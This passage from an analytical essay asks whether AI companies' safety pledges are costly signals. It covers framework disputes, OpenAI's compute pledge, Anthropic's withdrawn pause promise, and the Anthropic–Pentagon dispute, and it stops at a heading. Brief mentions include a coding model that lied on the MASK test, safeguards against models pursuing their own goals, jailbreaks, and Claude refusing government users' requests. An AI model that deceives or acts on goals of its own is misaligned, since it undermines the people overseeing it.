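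The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would want to do that anyway to sell the models. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early reflected good practice rather than causing it.

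### Did the cheaper commitments score higher?

Nobody has published what each commitment cost to keep, so the middle column below is a judgement based on the work each one seems to need.

| Commitment | Likely cost of keeping it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Report on models' abilities, limits and risks | Low: mostly writing | 64% |
| Share information about risks | Low: mostly meetings and forums | 53% |
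| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Low: often work the company wants to do anyway | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Low: prizes and staff to check reports | 34% |
| Label AI-made audio and images | Medium: engineering | 92% |
| Research risks to society | Medium: research staff | 55% |
| Red-team models | Medium: specialists and possible launch delays | 35% |
| Protect model weights | High: tight security that can slow research | 17% |

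The most expensive commitment, protecting model weights, did have the lowest score. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. But companies also have the most reason to keep quiet about this commitment. The score is uncertain too, since Wang and colleagues also give it as 23%. The discrepancy arises because the software company Palantir gets full marks in one of their tables but zero in their text.

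Among the other seven commitments, cost made little difference. The four low-cost ones average 47%. The three medium-cost ones average 61%, or 45% if the inflated score for labelling is excluded. Moving red-teaming from the medium-cost group to the expensive one would raise the expensive group's average from 17% to 26% and the medium-cost group's from 61% to 74%.

More companies showed that they had done the easy parts of a commitment than the hard parts. All 16 had joined a forum where they could share information about risks, but only nine showed that they had shared any with other companies, and only two with the government. All 16 described their models' abilities, but only five published safety evaluations. Seven showed that they red-teamed their models internally, but only two covered every risk on the White House's list. Similarly, members of the UN Global Compact improved on superficial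 measures but not on costly ones.

Vague wording also let companies keep promises while doing little. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a reward scheme would arguably still comply if it excluded many of the flaws in a company's models. Google, Microsoft and Meta had schemes that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

### Rules that companies interpret for themselves

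At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that specify which dangerous AI abilities would require stronger protections. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them were among the original 16, and the six original signatories that had not published one were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Publishing a framework costs very little, so cost can't explain much of their failure to do so.

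The frameworks can be expensive to follow, because a company may have to delay a model or add protections when the model reaches a threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, logs cases in which companies seem to have changed or violated their frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several such cases.

xAI published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control may be greater with such models, because they can act on their own. If the limit covered every model, xAI broke its promise within a week.

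In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The company's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet this requirement, but said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded the wording was not ambiguous.

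The dispute with Google was about whether it needed to publish new tests. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It then said that additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

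A log of disputes leaves out the many times a company followed its framework and nobody complained, so it can't show how often companies keep their commitments. The cases do show that a company often decides what its own promise means, usually when a stricter reading would delay a product.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it kept its promises. A company that had promised nothing could therefore still fail, and Anthropic came first even though the reviewers criticised it for retreating from earlier commitments.

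In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Axios reports Mistral's view that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own protections. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, so their grades depend more on what they had published.

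### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips. The pledge did not mention revenue, but when chips are scarce, using them for safety research can reduce sales because they can't also serve customers or train the next product.

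The same announcement invited researchers to apply for jobs, so OpenAI could start gaining recruits and goodwill immediately, while most of the cost would come over the following four years.

Less than a year later, the team no longer existed. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

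One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. The source's three possible readings of the 20% would require very different amounts of computing.

| Reading of the promise | Units in the first year | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 20 |
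| 2% a year for three years, then the rest | 2 | 20 |

According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If those percentages refer to roughly the same computing power, OpenAI fell far short under the first two readings but may have complied with the third. The four years don't end until July 2027.

The promise would also have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew. If OpenAI started with 100 units of computing power and doubled it every year, even 20 units would be only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year. Keeping the promise would therefore have taken the largest share of OpenAI's chips in the first year, when the team says it didn't get the computing power it was promised.

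OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones.

In the summer of 2024, a group of American senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment (U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024)). The company replied that it would, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, and Altman wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". In the original announcement, OpenAI also expected other teams to contribute, but to the specific problem of controlling superintelligent AI. Under the new wording, it could apparently also count testing it needed to do before launching a product.

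OpenAI therefore at least weakened its promise. Whether OpenAI also broke the promise depends on which reading of it is right and on whether anonymous accounts of internal budgets are accurate. A company sure it would deliver the full amount would have had little reason to leave the amount so unclear.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In a September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing more powerful models if it couldn't put the right protections in place in time. The promise cost the company little at first because none of its models yet needed the stricter protections, known as ASL-3.

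Anthropic's central promise first carried a real cost in May 2025. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, safety tests suggested that a new model, Claude Opus 4, might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic kept the promise by activating its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. It later said it had been able to do this alone and "at reasonable costs". Ordinary customers have little use for the answers these filters are meant to block, so Anthropic probably lost few sales.

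Anthropic had also been revising less prominent parts of the policy and continued to do so afterwards. The explanations in the table come from the company's own records, including its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Change | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Admitted finishing tests three days late, among other lapses, and extended the testing interval from three months to six | Frequent deadlines led to rushed, poorer tests |
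| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse was the likelier danger |
| July 2026 | Required unredacted risk reports to go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | The company was growing and some information was highly sensitive |

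Some of these changes may have been improvements, since one test every six months may reveal more than two hurried ones. But the May 2025 change took effect about a week before Claude Opus 4 came out, when a stricter standard might have delayed the launch. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing each change and admitting its lapses, because outsiders can't hold a company to account for changes it doesn't disclose.

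The promise to pause could have cost far more. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's sales were approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $5 billion a quarter. Existing models would keep selling during a pause, but some customers would leave for rivals' newer ones. If a three-month pause cost Anthropic a tenth of one quarter's sales, it would lose $500 million, plus any later revenue from customers who never came back.

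Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. It said it had not yet had to stop while its rivals carried on, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave three reasons: it was difficult to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, governments had shown little interest in safety rules, and one company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

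The promise was always conditional because it had an escape clause, as an Anthropic insider stresses in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

The withdrawal shows that Anthropic was unwilling to stay bound to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but not whether it is committed to safety or opportunistic. Suppose a pause would cost $500 million. A committed company might value the pause at $2 billion if rivals also paused, because the world would be safer, but at only $100 million if they raced ahead. It would therefore drop a promise to pause alone, just as an opportunistic company would.

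The replacement promises apply in narrower circumstances. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a significant lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections that it has not yet matched. Under these conditions, it would lose fewer sales by delaying than if careless rivals were close behind. The delay would also be more likely to reduce the danger, so a company committed to safety might choose the same conditions. Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether the conditions apply and will have to use its judgement. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

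The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped commitments to pause. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the institute noted that this support depended on leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each could verify. No company promised to pause first. These statements cost the companies almost nothing while such an agreement remains unlikely.

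Companies can pause without having promised to. In August 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A company can keep selling its products during a two-week pause in training. Pausing for as long as it takes to solve a safety problem would be a much harder test of its commitment to safety.

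### When a pledge becomes a duty

The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulations covered the same issues, and some now do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it.

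These rules make the promise from Seoul much less informative. Suppose outsiders think 30% of AI companies are committed to safety, and that without a law, 90% of committed companies and half of opportunists would publish a framework. Seeing a company publish one would then raise outsiders' estimate of the chance that it is committed from 30% to 44%. Once the law makes every company publish one, the estimate stays at 30%. In Europe, the decision to sign the code may still reveal something, but complying with it afterwards reveals much less.

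A company can still show willingness by promising more than the law requires. Anthropic supported SB 53 but didn't use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with it. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding protections attached. Anthropic says it wants to keep its own policy focused on the most important measures and deal with legal definitions elsewhere. Its promise to pause remained voluntary, so it could withdraw the promise two months later.

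The laws give companies a reason to write their legal frameworks this way, because each promise they add is one they can be fined for breaking. A demanding commitment in a legal framework is therefore better evidence than the same words in a voluntary policy, but not much better, because SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even if only a fifth of the $500 million in sales lost to a three-month delay were profit, the delay would cost 100 times as much as the fine. A company could also rewrite its framework before the commitment cost it anything.

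In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks nationally. If Congress did this, American companies could stop publishing their frameworks, and outsiders could again learn something about each company's commitment to safety from whether it kept publishing.

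## Which AI companies have turned away paying customers, and what does it show?

An AI company that promises to test its models or publish a safety framework can still sell to anyone who will pay. A few companies have gone further and refused particular customers. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all did so within four days in June 2020, when people were protesting the police killing of George Floyd. The protests drew attention to facial recognition, software that matches a picture of a face against a database of photographs.

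### The facial-recognition halts of 2020

IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software, and that it opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. CNBC reported that the business had never brought in significant revenue. Three years later, The Verge revealed that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract from Britain's Home Office to build a biometrics system that would match faces as well as fingerprints for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the system wasn't general-purpose and couldn't pick faces out of a crowd on video. Whether the contract broke IBM's promise depends on how one reads "general-purpose". The contract was probably worth more than the business IBM had given up.

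Amazon did have police customers to lose. On 10 June it stopped police from using its Rekognition software to compare faces for a year, and in 2021 it extended the halt indefinitely. But these customers paid very little. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the best-known users, was paying about $7 a month. Ten thousand such customers would have brought in $840,000 a year, about what Amazon took in every minute or two. The halt also covers only face comparison by police in criminal investigations, so it didn't clearly rule out an FBI project using Rekognition that came to light in 2024.

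Microsoft said on 11 June 2020 that it did not sell facial recognition to American police departments and wouldn't until the country had a national law on it. Its president, Brad Smith, had said a year earlier that it had turned down a Californian police force that wanted the software in its cars and body cameras. In 2024 Microsoft wrote a similar ban into its rules for customers who use OpenAI's models through its cloud. The 2020 pledge doesn't clearly cover federal agencies, though. Emails obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union show that Microsoft had tried to interest the federal Drug Enforcement Administration in facial recognition a few years before it made the pledge.

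None of the three gave up much, and the reward for making such a promise was unusually high that week, so an opportunistic company might well have made the same one. IBM later accepted a large order for work close to what it had renounced. Neither of the other two is known to have received such an order.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority owners from China and other countries it considers authoritarian. It had already restricted sales within those countries. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), the wider ban covered these companies' overseas operations because Anthropic thought foreign subsidiaries could obtain its technology for military purposes.

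Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had chosen to forgo "several hundred million dollars" by blocking these sales.

Both estimates could be right, because Anthropic was growing quickly. In October 2025, Amodei said in a statement published by Anthropic that its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $7 billion. By February it was about $14 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. If Chinese-owned companies would have supplied 3% of sales throughout, the ban would have cost Anthropic $210 million a year at October's run rate and $420 million a year at February's.

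But the 3% is only an illustration, and Anthropic didn't explain how it arrived at either figure or what period each covered. Amodei gave the higher estimate during a dispute with the Pentagon, when the company had a reason to emphasise what it had given up for American security. The lost profit was also smaller than the lost revenue, particularly if Anthropic was short of computing power and could sell the withheld capacity to other customers.

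OpenAI began blocking software developers in China from its models in 2024, though Microsoft continued to offer those models to some business customers there through its own cloud. So Semafor wasn't quite right to describe Anthropic's later ban as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's ban was new because it was based on who owned a customer instead of where the customer was. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy from a supplier that checked only location. In October 2025 Amodei claimed that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies. If so, its rivals were free to take the customers it refused.

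The ban may also have protected Anthropic's business. According to *The China Clause*, Zhou's (2026) summary of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, the company warned that outsiders have tried to copy its models by querying them systematically, which could help competitors launch cheaper products. Refusing Chinese AI developers would make such copying harder. Preventing copying can't fully explain why the ban also covers Chinese-owned carmakers and banks, although a narrower rule might have been easier to evade.

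Politics is another possible motive. In his October statement, Amodei answered critics by listing the ways Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration, and he cited the China ban in his argument about protecting America's lead in AI. An opportunistic company might have been willing to give up $200 million a year for goodwill in Washington.

The cost may not last, either. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that future American rules could prevent it from serving customers linked to China. If the government introduces such a rule in early 2027, Anthropic's own ban will have cost it less than two years of revenue from those customers. Similarly, leaving Russia in 2022 would have cost Rockwool only about three years of revenue from there.

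### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's other refusal angered the administration. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets without human control. These limits seem to have cost the company nothing at first. The Pentagon gave it a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

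Judge Rita Lin described what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the military's new AI portal. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws had not anticipated. Anthropic's terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, so the company was not refusing military work in general.

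On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause AI development, defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

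The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's promise had cost almost nothing to make but had become very expensive to keep, much like Calder's promise never to sell software for tracking union organisers.

### The terms that rivals accepted

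OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The part of the contract it published allowed the military to use its models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using them for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep control of its technical safeguards. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work. Google's April 2026 agreement, described earlier, covers lawful purposes but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

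OpenAI and Google could therefore say that they had limits much like Anthropic's. The difference is clearest in OpenAI's original clause on weapons. If the Pentagon changed its policy to let an AI system choose and attack targets alone, and no law forbade this, Anthropic's prohibition would still apply but OpenAI's clause would no longer prevent it. A limit that only repeats the customer's own rules costs the seller nothing, which may be why the Pentagon could accept it. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

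These agreements also confirm that Anthropic gave up business it could have had, because competitors took up the same kind of work on terms that Anthropic had turned down. If no one else had wanted the work, outsiders couldn't tell whether it would have brought in any money.

Anthropic's limits on the military's use of Claude exist only in the contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's version of Claude and cannot see what soldiers ask it, so the military could have broken them without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic demonstrably refused to remove the prohibitions, but that refusal did not ensure that nobody used Claude in those ways.

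### What Anthropic gave up and what the government took away

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and three executives submitted sworn estimates of the damage. The amounts below come from The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, and the last column is a judgement about the cause of each loss. The rows overlap, so the amounts can't be added together.

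| Business at risk | Estimate | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | Mostly Anthropic's refusal |
| All public-sector business, if defence contractors also left | More than $500 million a year | Partly refusal, mostly punishment |
| A partner's switch to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project | More than $100 million in expected sales | Punishment |
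| Disrupted talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Punishment |
| The whole company's revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | Mostly punishment |

The Pentagon was always free to choose another supplier, so Anthropic could expect to lose its Pentagon contracts if it refused. The first row is therefore the best estimate of the revenue it chose to give up. The $200 million agreement is a poorer measure because it was a maximum spread over two years and left out contracts that Anthropic expected to win later.

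Most of the other losses happened because the government did more than choose another supplier. A bank buying help with its software has no stake in who controls autonomous weapons, but it may worry about angering Washington. According to The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the resulting losses would depend on how customers interpreted the government's actions. If they thought the ban covered only Pentagon work, Anthropic stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. If defence contractors thought any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their own government contracts, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from them.

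For comparison, Rao said Anthropic had earned just over $5 billion since it began selling its products. But he was describing what could happen if the ban stayed in place, and Anthropic had to show serious harm to persuade a judge to suspend it. The executives made these statements under oath, so they had good reason not to invent figures, but they could still choose pessimistic assumptions.

The punishment also matters when judging Anthropic's motives, because Hegseth had threatened it before Amodei refused. Suppose it would cost Anthropic $3 billion in revenue. If Amodei thought Hegseth was probably bluffing and put the chance of punishment at 5%, the expected cost of refusing was $300 million, including the $150 million of Pentagon business Anthropic would lose either way. If he put the chance at 40%, the expected cost was $1.35 billion. At February's run rate, those amounts were about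 2% and 10% of a year's revenue. Even 2% is a larger share than Google stood to lose by dropping Maven.

The Brazilian soy traders faced a similar choice when Mato Grosso threatened their tax breaks, and most left the moratorium. Anthropic kept its limits despite a larger threat relative to its size, though it had less time to think and a better chance of getting a court to intervene.

Some of the losses the government later imposed may not have been responses to the refusal. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Zhou. The revenue Anthropic lost during the suspension wasn't a voluntary sacrifice, and it would count as a cost of the refusal only if the restrictions were part of the government's punishment for the refusal.

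### What the courts decided

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Her order didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and in June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026).

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and that officials raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. The law Hegseth had used defines such a risk as one from an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet that definition and couldn't alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it.

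Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin had described the same events differently, writing that the best-known refusals involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and that Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

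The disagreement affects how much of Anthropic's loss came from the refusal itself. If Katsas is right, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because the company kept the two prohibitions, and any other company that insisted on them would have risked the same. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have kept them and lost much less by refusing quietly, and the extra losses would have come from speaking out.

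On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Lawyers have advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*), so the losses could grow even though Lin struck down Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties.

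### Commitment, publicity or a mistake?

There is a good case that Anthropic refused because it cared about the two prohibitions. It knew what punishment had been threatened, and competitors were ready to replace it. Amodei had defended the limits in private emails since December, before the news coverage began, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also spent weeks privately exchanging draft clauses, which a company that wanted only publicity would have had less reason to do.

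Hegseth, however, called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and his under-secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations. The publicity was valuable. On 28 February, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American app store. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, which suggests that its stand appealed to the kind of people AI companies compete to hire.

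But the refusal could have been a marketing decision only if Anthropic expected this goodwill to be worth more than the business it was risking. That is plausible if Anthropic thought Hegseth was bluffing. His two threats did contradict each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. It is less plausible if Anthropic took the threats seriously, because app downloads bring in little money compared with large business contracts.

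Political positioning explains the China ban better than it explains the Pentagon refusal. The ban fitted the administration's hostility to China, while the refusal led the president to call Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Anthropic may have given up on winning over the administration by then and wanted support from its opponents. But Amodei probably didn't want a lasting break, because he continued to negotiate and in April met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Anthropic's Mythos model.

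The negotiations may simply have broken down. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Hegseth had already formally signed the designation, but Anthropic did not yet know. The same day, a news site published an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone. If both sides expected a compromise, the refusal shows that Anthropic was willing to risk the business for better terms, but not necessarily that it was willing to lose it.

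Even after being punished, Anthropic had not accepted the Pentagon's clause by late 2026, but giving in might not have helped. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral judgements into Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. If Anthropic believed that too, it had little to gain by giving in, so its persistence is weaker evidence of its commitment than the original refusal.

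How much the original refusal should count depends on how likely an opportunist would be to refuse too. Suppose outsiders initially gave Anthropic a 30% chance of being committed to these limits, and that a committed company would refuse 80% of the time. If an opportunist would refuse 20% of the time, the refusal raises the estimate to 63%. If an opportunist would refuse 60% of the time, because it wanted the publicity and was confident that Hegseth was bluffing, the estimate rises only to 36%.

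The estimate applies only to these two limits, not to everything Anthropic says about safety. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week, perhaps because it valued that promise less or expected keeping it to cost more.

### What the company's growth can't settle

After the dispute, Anthropic's annual revenue run rate rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it confidentially filed a draft prospectus, according to Particle News. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is equivalent to $67 billion a year.

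Anthropic was already growing extremely fast before the government acted, so its later sales are weak evidence for the marketing explanation, which predicts that the refusal would bring in at least as much revenue as it lost. Its run rate had increased sevenfold in the nine months before October 2025, and its sales were surging at the start of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that the company has more than 300,000 business customers and leads in computer programming. Customers in that field probably care less about a supplier's stand on surveillance than about how well its software works. Mowshowitz links the slower growth in the third quarter to some unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI, which suggests the quality of Anthropic's models affected sales much more than its reputation for principle.

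The growth doesn't prove the punishment was harmless, either. Anthropic's revenue in the second and third quarters was about $28 billion. If it lost $3 billion of sales in those six months, its revenue would otherwise have been about 11% higher, a difference that is hard to detect in a company growing this quickly. In September Anthropic was still saying that the designation had cost it billions, according to C4ISRNet's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The growth also doesn't show that Rao's forecast was wrong, because he predicted what would happen if the government's actions stood, and Lin suspended them 17 days after Anthropic sued.

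Growth also can't show what Anthropic expected when it refused. A committed company that prepared for a heavy loss and got lucky would have reported the same revenue in October as an opportunistic one that foresaw the boom and realised it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

Anthropic's refusal became easier to sustain as the company grew. The $150 million of Pentagon business was about 1.1% of its annualised revenue in February but only 0.2% by the third quarter. A struggling company that gave up the same amount would have provided stronger evidence of its priorities.

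The prospectus is more cautious about the dispute, presenting it to investors as a risk rather than as good for business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. Anthropic also told investors that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or ask for extra protection in their contracts. These warnings don't show that any of the losses occurred. Companies can be sued for leaving serious risks out of a prospectus, so they tend to list everything that might go wrong.

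Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If the company thought its sacrifices appealed to investors, one would expect the prospectus to emphasize them. Anthropic may also want to reassure future shareholders that it won't make many more.

Those shareholders will have limited power to change Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company's seven founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its stated mission against shareholders' profits. This makes new owners less likely to abandon the two limits, as can happen when a founder sells a company, but the founders could still change their own minds.

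Anthropic may find it easier to drop its prohibition on fully autonomous weapons than its prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans. It says such surveillance violates fundamental rights, an objection that better technology won't remove, but its main argument against the weapons is that today's AI is too unreliable. As its models improve, Anthropic could drop the weapons prohibition and say that the reason for it no longer applies. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the models had become reliable enough or the contracts had become too valuable to refuse.

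## How can outsiders check that the revenue was really given up?

The figures for how much revenue Anthropic's refusals cost came from Anthropic. Outsiders can't confirm them from its accounts, because accounts record the sales a company made, not the ones it turned down. A refusal shows up at most as a shortfall in revenue, and outsiders have to estimate its size.

The calculation itself is short:

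net cost = (expected sales − actual sales) × margin − profit on sales gained elsewhere

Suppose the customer Calder shunned had been cutting back and would have bought $60 million of software this year. It still pays Calder $10 million for maintenance, so the forgone revenue is the difference between the two. At a 20% margin, that revenue would have brought in $10 million of profit. Other buyers attracted by the pledge bring in $4 million of profit, so the net cost is $6 million. Calder could claim a net cost of $50 million by choosing a flattering figure for each of these amounts.

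| Term | Fair figure | Flattering figure | Net cost if only this term changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sales | $60 million | $100 million, the customer's best year | $14 million |
| Actual sales | $10 million | Zero, leaving out maintenance | $8 million |
| Margin on lost sales | 20% | 50%, ignoring costs Calder can avoid | $21 million |
| Profit gained elsewhere | $4 million | Zero | $10 million |
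| All four together | | | $50 million |

A company may also want the loss to look small, since its shareholders read the announcement. It can give the public a large figure for lost revenue and tell investors that profits won't suffer. Both statements may be accurate, because a company can lose revenue without losing profit.

### Which evidence is strongest

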